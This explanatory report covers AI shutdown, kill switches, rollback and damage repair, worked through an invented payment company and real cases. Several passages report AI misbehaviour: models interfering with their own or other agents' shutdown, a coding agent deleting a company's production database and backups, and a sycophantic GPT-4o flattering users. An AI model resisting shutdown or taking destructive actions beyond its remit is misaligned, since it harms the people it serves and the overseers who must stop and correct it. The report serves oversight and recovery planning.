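A fallback also makes people more willing to order a stop. Maharaj, in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, argues that without backups, people probably won't use an off switch because the economic cost is so large. For the payment company, if the simpler program reduces the cost of a pause from $10 a second to $3, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that an alarm is genuine exceeds 0.3%, compared with 1% before.

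Staff lose skills they don't use. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic flight systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft quickly. A nurse or plant operator who has always worked with an AI system's recommendations may never have learned the manual procedure.

Regular practice without the AI system keeps those skills current and shows how long a takeover takes. A plant might set a target of 30 minutes to reach stable manual control, then test it on a night shift with recently hired operators. Staff also need instruments and written procedures that still work when the AI system is off.

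A shutdown also requires enough staff, because a team that can handle one failure at a time may not cope when every system needs help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone out. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

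### Shutdown drills

Homeland Security News Wire calls for a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and stopped acting. It recommends running the drill on agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what agents do together, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests a more detailed test. An employee gives an agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier. The employee withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Both articles are opinion pieces, and neither reports results from a drill.

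The payment company could run this test on a copy of its service with a dummy bank. It should record when the last payment reached the dummy bank and when an independent check found nothing left running. The check might take 2 minutes with one agent and 25 with all 200, because staff would have more queues to inspect and would have to trace tasks on other machines. In a real incident, keeping the agents paused during the check would cost $15,000, so the company has a reason to speed up the check as well as the shutdown itself.

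A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown will work reliably. If one stop in 20 failed, the company would still have a 60% chance of passing ten drills in a row. It would need to pass 59 in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 20. That would take about two months with one automated drill a night, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the drills. The company should test again after a change to the agents or their tools.

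A drill could also test OpenAI's planned tool for halting evaluations by workload, agent or task. In July 2026 its agents were working in several separate evaluations, so ending one run would have left the others active. The tool could stop all runs of one type together if OpenAI has labelled each run correctly. OpenAI's August report gave no target time for a complete halt, but a drill could measure how long one takes and check for runs that the labels missed.

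California may eventually require outside checks of AI shutdown mechanisms. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 asking for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for frontier models, with continuing independent verification that they work.

### Commercial kill switches

Several companies sell products under the name "kill switch" or make similar promises.

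| Company | Claim |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Ends an agent where it runs, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its access to the company's network |
| JetStream Security | Stops one agent without affecting others, and can reverse the stop |
| NVIDIA | Its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary |

These are the vendors' own claims, and no independent test of any of the three products appears to be public. Khan tested the controls built into open-source frameworks, which are a different kind of product.

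JetStream says its shutdowns can be precise because each agent has its own access rights, which its product traces to a responsible owner (Help Net Security, *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, 2026). A buyer could test this with two agents that share a helper. JetStream also promises that a stop is reversible, meaning that the customer can restore an agent's access, but restoring access does not reverse the agent's payments.

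NVIDIA's claim rests on a sound principle, since Sentry watches agents from a part of the system separate from the computer they run on. But stopping an agent in milliseconds may barely shorten the whole response. The payment company's response takes 3 seconds on average, and sending the stop order accounts for only 0.2 of them. Even if new hardware made that step almost instant, the response would still take 2.8 seconds. A misdirected payment also might not trigger the hardware, because an agent that pays the wrong account through the usual bank has not left its boundary.

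Ariel Parnes told Cybernews that staff also have to identify the right agent in time and prove afterwards what it did. A useful independent test would therefore time the whole sequence from the first harmful action, with several agents running and some work already queued.

### Limits of shutdown

An operator can shut down only the systems it controls. Gulf News notes that a provider controls its own service but not copies of the model that others run independently. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot withdraw them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, says that AI is already on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

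Some buyers want models that a foreign company or government cannot switch off. Two researchers at the University of Surrey advise the UK to deploy frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". That would keep British services running through a shutdown like the one Anthropic's customers experienced in June 2026, but it could also leave more copies running when a shutdown is justified. Organisations can still block other people's agents from their own systems. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security recommends in IT Brew that they do this and also control the agents they run themselves.

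Other services may depend on the system being shut down. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt business processes overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be more exposed, because many of them are likely to depend on the same few models. A second supplier would help only if its product runs on a different model.

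Sometimes an AI system can be stopped, but nobody has the right to stop it. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable stop. In four-fifths of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical, Financial Express reports.

Models may also resist shutdown. Researchers reported in 2025 that some AI models interfered with their own shutdown in tests, and a September 2026 study found models interfering with the shutdown of other agents. *The Law of Stop* says that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot "alter, disable, or circumvent". The payment company would therefore need to block payments at the payment tool or the bank, and no agent could hold the credentials to lift the block.

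An agent can also shut down too readily. *The Law of Stop* describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. An external shutdown control can also accept a false order, so it has to verify the sender without relying on the agent's judgement.

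## Rolling back and repairing the damage

If the invented payment company takes an hour to stop its agents, it will be left with faulty software on its machines, wrong entries in its ledger and $3.6 million that has gone to other people's bank accounts. People may use "rollback" to mean repairing any of these, but each needs its own repair.

| Task | In the payment service | What the company needs beforehand |
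|---|---|---|
| Restore the system | Reinstall the earlier agent software | A tested earlier version, with the prompts, tool settings and memory that match it |
| Restore the data | Correct the ledger and the agents' memory | Backups that the agents cannot alter, and a log of every action |
| Undo outside effects | Recover the money and pay the right suppliers | A way to list everyone affected, and recalls and refunds agreed in advance |

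The company might reinstall the software in ten minutes, correct the ledger in a day and spend weeks recovering the money.

### Keeping an earlier version ready

An earlier version is useful only if it still works with the data and tools it depends on. Suppose the company's update moved suppliers' account numbers to a new field in its records. If staff reinstalled only the old software, it would read the old field, which might be empty or out of date. The company can avoid this by saving the software, prompts, tool settings and data format under one version number and restoring them together.

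A company that rents its model may no longer have access to the earlier version. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 11 December 2026 for OpenAI's withdrawal of the original GPT-5 models from its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Requests for a withdrawn model normally fail. Google instead planned to redirect requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from 1 December. Staff could easily overlook a redirection, because the software keeps running even though the answers change. A rollback plan should therefore record the withdrawal date of each fallback model.

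Whether a version counts as "known good" depends on what its developer measured. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. In OpenAI's tests, the new version made more factual errors on all six measures than the version from three weeks earlier, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). It still made fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Restoring the version from three weeks earlier would improve accuracy but might bring back the flattery, though OpenAI published no comparison of how flattering the two versions were.

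A good record can also go out of date. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people find new ways to extend a model long after its release, for example by connecting it to tools. Harmless behavior when a model could only answer questions does not establish that it is safe with a company's banking credentials.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took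 about 24 hours. The rollback was therefore complete about five days after the release began.

OpenAI had some warning before the release, because several expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. User approval was a poor test for sycophancy because people may like a model that flatters them.

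The training had the same weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It suspected that this and several other changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. Restoring the previous model removed all the changes at once, so OpenAI did not have to find the cause first.

The prompt change gave users some relief while OpenAI carried out the slower rollback. OpenAI says the full rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. An operator that can make a quick partial correction has less reason to rush when replacing a model.

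Restoring the older model did not undo the sycophantic model's effect on people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Infobae reports that one Reddit user said the chatbot had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. The older model could give that person better advice only if they asked again. Stored data may also have mattered, because OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user worsen the sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

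### Backups that an agent cannot delete

The coding agent that deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds shows how hard it can be to tell what is recoverable. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent ran into a credential problem on 24 April 2026 and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS's regular backups were on the same volume, and the newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

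The company restored that copy, but customers were already arriving at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation e-mails and records from Stripe, their payment processor. Firms that had joined in the past three months had no account in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

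On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps off-site disaster backups for all customers. The deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all its data back but does not say which copy Railway used.

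Crane could not reach the backups and had written that the deletion destroyed them, but Railway could still recover the data. A customer should find out in advance what copies its provider holds and how long a restoration takes. PocketOS needed its bookings on Saturday morning, so data that came back on Monday was two days late for the people at the counters. A company that resumes work on an old copy also has to merge two databases afterwards, because the recovered one lacks anything entered in the meantime.

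Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent had used the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) has since added the same delay to the API. Replit (2025), which also hosts software, keeps deleted databases for seven days. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff notice 63 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday, they have missed a 48-hour window but are still within a seven-day one.

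Other deletions ended differently depending on where the surviving copies were.

| What disappeared | What survived | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's 48,218 files, in 103 seconds | Nothing usable, because the agent also damaged the project's local version history | Files lost |
| A law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Copies in Dropbox, an online file store | Files recovered |
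| The finished edit of a Swedish television series | The raw footage | Season to be recut, with the broadcast moved from November 2026 to 2027 |

TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes the first case, which comes from a developer's Reddit post that has since been deleted. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* covers the second. An AI agent's role in the third is disputed. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system.

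A protected backup needs its own credentials as well as its own location. If the payment agents can log in to a backup store in another city, they can delete the copies there too. The store can accept new copies from the agents while blocking any request to change or delete old ones. Staff also need to practise restoring from the backup, because a backup system can fail without anyone noticing until they need it.

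Backups have to go back further than the time it takes to discover a fault. Suppose the company keeps daily backups for a week, and someone finds a false account number that an agent wrote into the supplier register ten days ago. Every remaining backup contains it. Keeping one copy a month for a year would cost little and would leave the company with a clean version.

### Rebuilding the ledger from a log

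If the company restores its ledger to the moment before the faulty hour, it loses the records of 28,800 correct payments along with the 7,200 wrong ones. It can re-enter the correct ones from an action log, which lists each payment with its time, amount, account number, invoice and the software version that made it. Like the backups, the log should be stored where the agents can add data but not change it.

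Staff have to disconnect the software from the bank before they replay the log. Otherwise the software could carry out the entries instead of just recording them, and send the 28,800 correct payments a second time. That would pay out another $14.4 million in error, this time to genuine suppliers.

The ledger should also still list the 7,200 misdirected payments, marked as errors. The money did leave the company's account, so a ledger without them would no longer match the bank's records.

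### A rollback step by step

The agents stay paused while the company works through these steps:

1. **Find out what changed and when.** The log shows that wrong account numbers began with the update, which points to the agent software. A drop in quality can also come from parts that nobody suspects. Idealogeek's *Pourquoi les anciennes IA semblent devenir moins bonnes après une nouvelle sortie*, a secondary report, attributes one decline in Anthropic's Claude to a memory bug and a new instruction to be brief.
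2. **Choose the version.** The company wants the newest version that ran at full load without this fault and has no serious known security hole. The version just before the update is the obvious candidate, but it may contain the same flaw in a dormant form, as CrowdStrike's software did for months.
3. **Restore the matching parts on every machine.** Each agent reports an identifying code calculated from its software, prompt and settings, and staff check that all 200 codes are the same. One machine left on a different version can be enough to cause another failure.
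4. **Clean the stored data.** During the faulty hour, agents may have saved wrong account numbers in memory as a supplier's usual account. Staff set aside everything the agents wrote since the update and compare it with a copy of the register from before.
5. **Repeat the failure safely.** The restored agents process the same 36,000 invoices with a dummy bank. If none goes wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate on invoices like these is below about one in 12,000.
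6. **Reopen in stages.** Two agents start first. In 50 minutes they make 300 payments, enough for a 95% chance of seeing any fault that affects at least 1% of payments. If all is well, 20 agents resume, and then all 200.

The last step creates pressure to hurry. If the process takes six hours, 216,000 payments will be waiting by the end. Agents that can work 10% faster than usual would need 60 hours to clear them while keeping up with new invoices. The company needs its payment caps more than usual during this period, because it has just had a failure and is running at an unusually high load, but managers may want to lift them to clear the backlog sooner.

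Some users can regain full access before the final stage. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that limits how often customers can use a misused model but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy companies. The developer keeps the limit for several months, until it has identified those responsible and added safeguards. The payment company could similarly begin with suppliers whose account numbers staff have confirmed by phone.

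### Compensating actions

A company cannot delete a completed bank transfer, but it can ask for the money back. Software engineers call this a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out the idea in 1987 for long database transactions. Each step has a matching step that offsets it, and if the sequence fails partway, the software offsets the completed steps in reverse order. The result may differ from the original state, as when a supplier receives the right sum a week late.

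Recalls, refunds and correction notices are compensating actions. The payment company can carry them out faster if it has already agreed with its bank how to submit thousands of recalls at once and has decided who may approve refunds. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that AI developers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict or withdraw a model. The payment company could also specify in its supplier contracts how either side returns a mistaken payment.

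Speed matters because recipients may spend or move the money. Suppose all $3.6 million is still in the receiving accounts when the agents stop, and recipients withdraw 10% of what remains each hour. The bank accepts recall requests for 24 hours after the stop and returns whatever is left when it receives one. These terms are invented, and real ones vary between payment systems.

recoverable share after t hours = 0.9ᵗ, up to 24 hours

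| Hours from halt to recall | Recoverable share | Recoverable money |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | $3.60 million |
| 1 | 90% | $3.24 million |
| 2 | 81% | $2.92 million |
| 4 | 66% | $2.36 million |
| 8 | 43% | $1.55 million |
| 12 | 28% | $1.02 million |
| 24 | 8% | $0.29 million |
| More than 24 | 0% | $0 |

Delaying the recall costs $360,000 in the first hour and about $139,000 in the tenth, so the company should begin the recall before it repairs the software. The agents are already paused, and delaying the repair by an hour would cost much less.

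How quickly the company can send the requests depends on its log. If staff trace 20 payments an hour by hand and recall each batch as they finish it, they will reach only 480 of the 7,200 payments before the window closes and recover about $83,000. If a program can compare the logged account numbers with the supplier register and produce the full list within an hour, the company will recover $3.24 million.

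The company could save that hour by recalling all 36,000 payments at once, but this would also take money back from 28,800 suppliers who had received the right amount. If each of them lost $50 in late fees and borrowing costs, their losses would total $1.44 million, four times what the company would gain.

The correct suppliers are still waiting for their money. Paying them immediately takes $3.6 million in cash, and a company with $1.5 million in reserve could pay only 3,000 of the 7,200 before the recalled money came back. It would need a loan or a list of which suppliers to pay first, and both are easier to arrange before the failure.

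### Knight Capital's removal of new code

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release, and one attempt to reverse the release made the problem worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 engineers moved the counting elsewhere and did not retest the function. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the marker on incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg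 on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers.

When the market opened, seven servers processed the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. The eventual loss averaged roughly $170,000 per second while the fault ran.

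While looking for the cause, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders kept arriving with the marker, which now triggered the old code on those servers too, so they began to repeat the eighth server's mistake. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share reaching the defective function would have risen from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not estimate how much of the loss this caused.

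An operator can roll back a system without knowing the cause of the harm if the earlier version can handle the inputs it will now receive. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o because its earlier model could handle the same conversations as the new one. At Knight, removing the new code did not recreate the earlier system, because the old code received orders with a marker whose meaning had changed. Knight could have avoided the risk of rolling back by disconnecting the router before working on it. The SEC criticised the company for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

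Knight had also missed an earlier sign. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

Reinstalling the right software could not reverse the trades or their effect on other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. In addition to its trading loss, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

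### Other reasons not to go back

An earlier version may have a security hole that the update closed, but going back to it for a short time can still be reasonable. Suppose the old payment software gives attackers a 1% chance each day of stealing $2 million, an average loss of $20,000 a day. Keeping the agents paused costs $864,000 a day, so the company would do better to run the old version while it repairs the new one. Pausing would be cheaper if attackers were already using the hole and the daily chance of theft were above 43%. A company with only $1.5 million in reserve might not accept even the 1% risk unless a payment cap limited the possible theft.

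Customers may also have come to depend on what the new version can do, which O'Brien and colleagues warn can make it difficult for a developer to restrict a model. If a supplier's own software now relies on a message format that the update introduced, restoring the old format could break that software. The company might instead switch off the faulty feature and keep the rest of the update. In this case, it could have the payment tool take account numbers only from the supplier register until engineers fixed how the agents read invoices.

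A rollback also wastes time if the new version didn't cause the problem, as when a bank has changed its account-number format or an intruder still holds valid credentials. Before reinstalling the old version, the company can often check for this by testing it on a few of that day's failed invoices. If they fail again, the engineers need to look for another cause.

### What cannot be undone

**Leaked secrets** differ in how much an operator can do about them. The operator can replace a stolen password within minutes, which prevents further use but does not reverse what the thief has already done with it. If a customer's medical history leaks, the operator can tell the customer, ask websites to remove copies and watch for misuse, but it cannot replace the history or take back what people have already read.

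Released weights can stay in use even after the developer publishes a corrected model. People who prefer the flawed model can keep their copies, and those who misuse it have the most reason to do so. The developer can still warn others about the flaw so that they can defend their systems.

Lost originals may be impossible to recreate. A company can rebuild a ledger from bank records, but it cannot recover a year of writing with no backup, or the only recording of an event.

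**Physical injury** may heal, but it can't be undone. If an AI system has set a drug pump to the wrong dose, restoring the earlier software protects later patients, but anyone already harmed still needs medical care. The operator can pay for treatment and lost earnings, and compensate the family if the injury is fatal.
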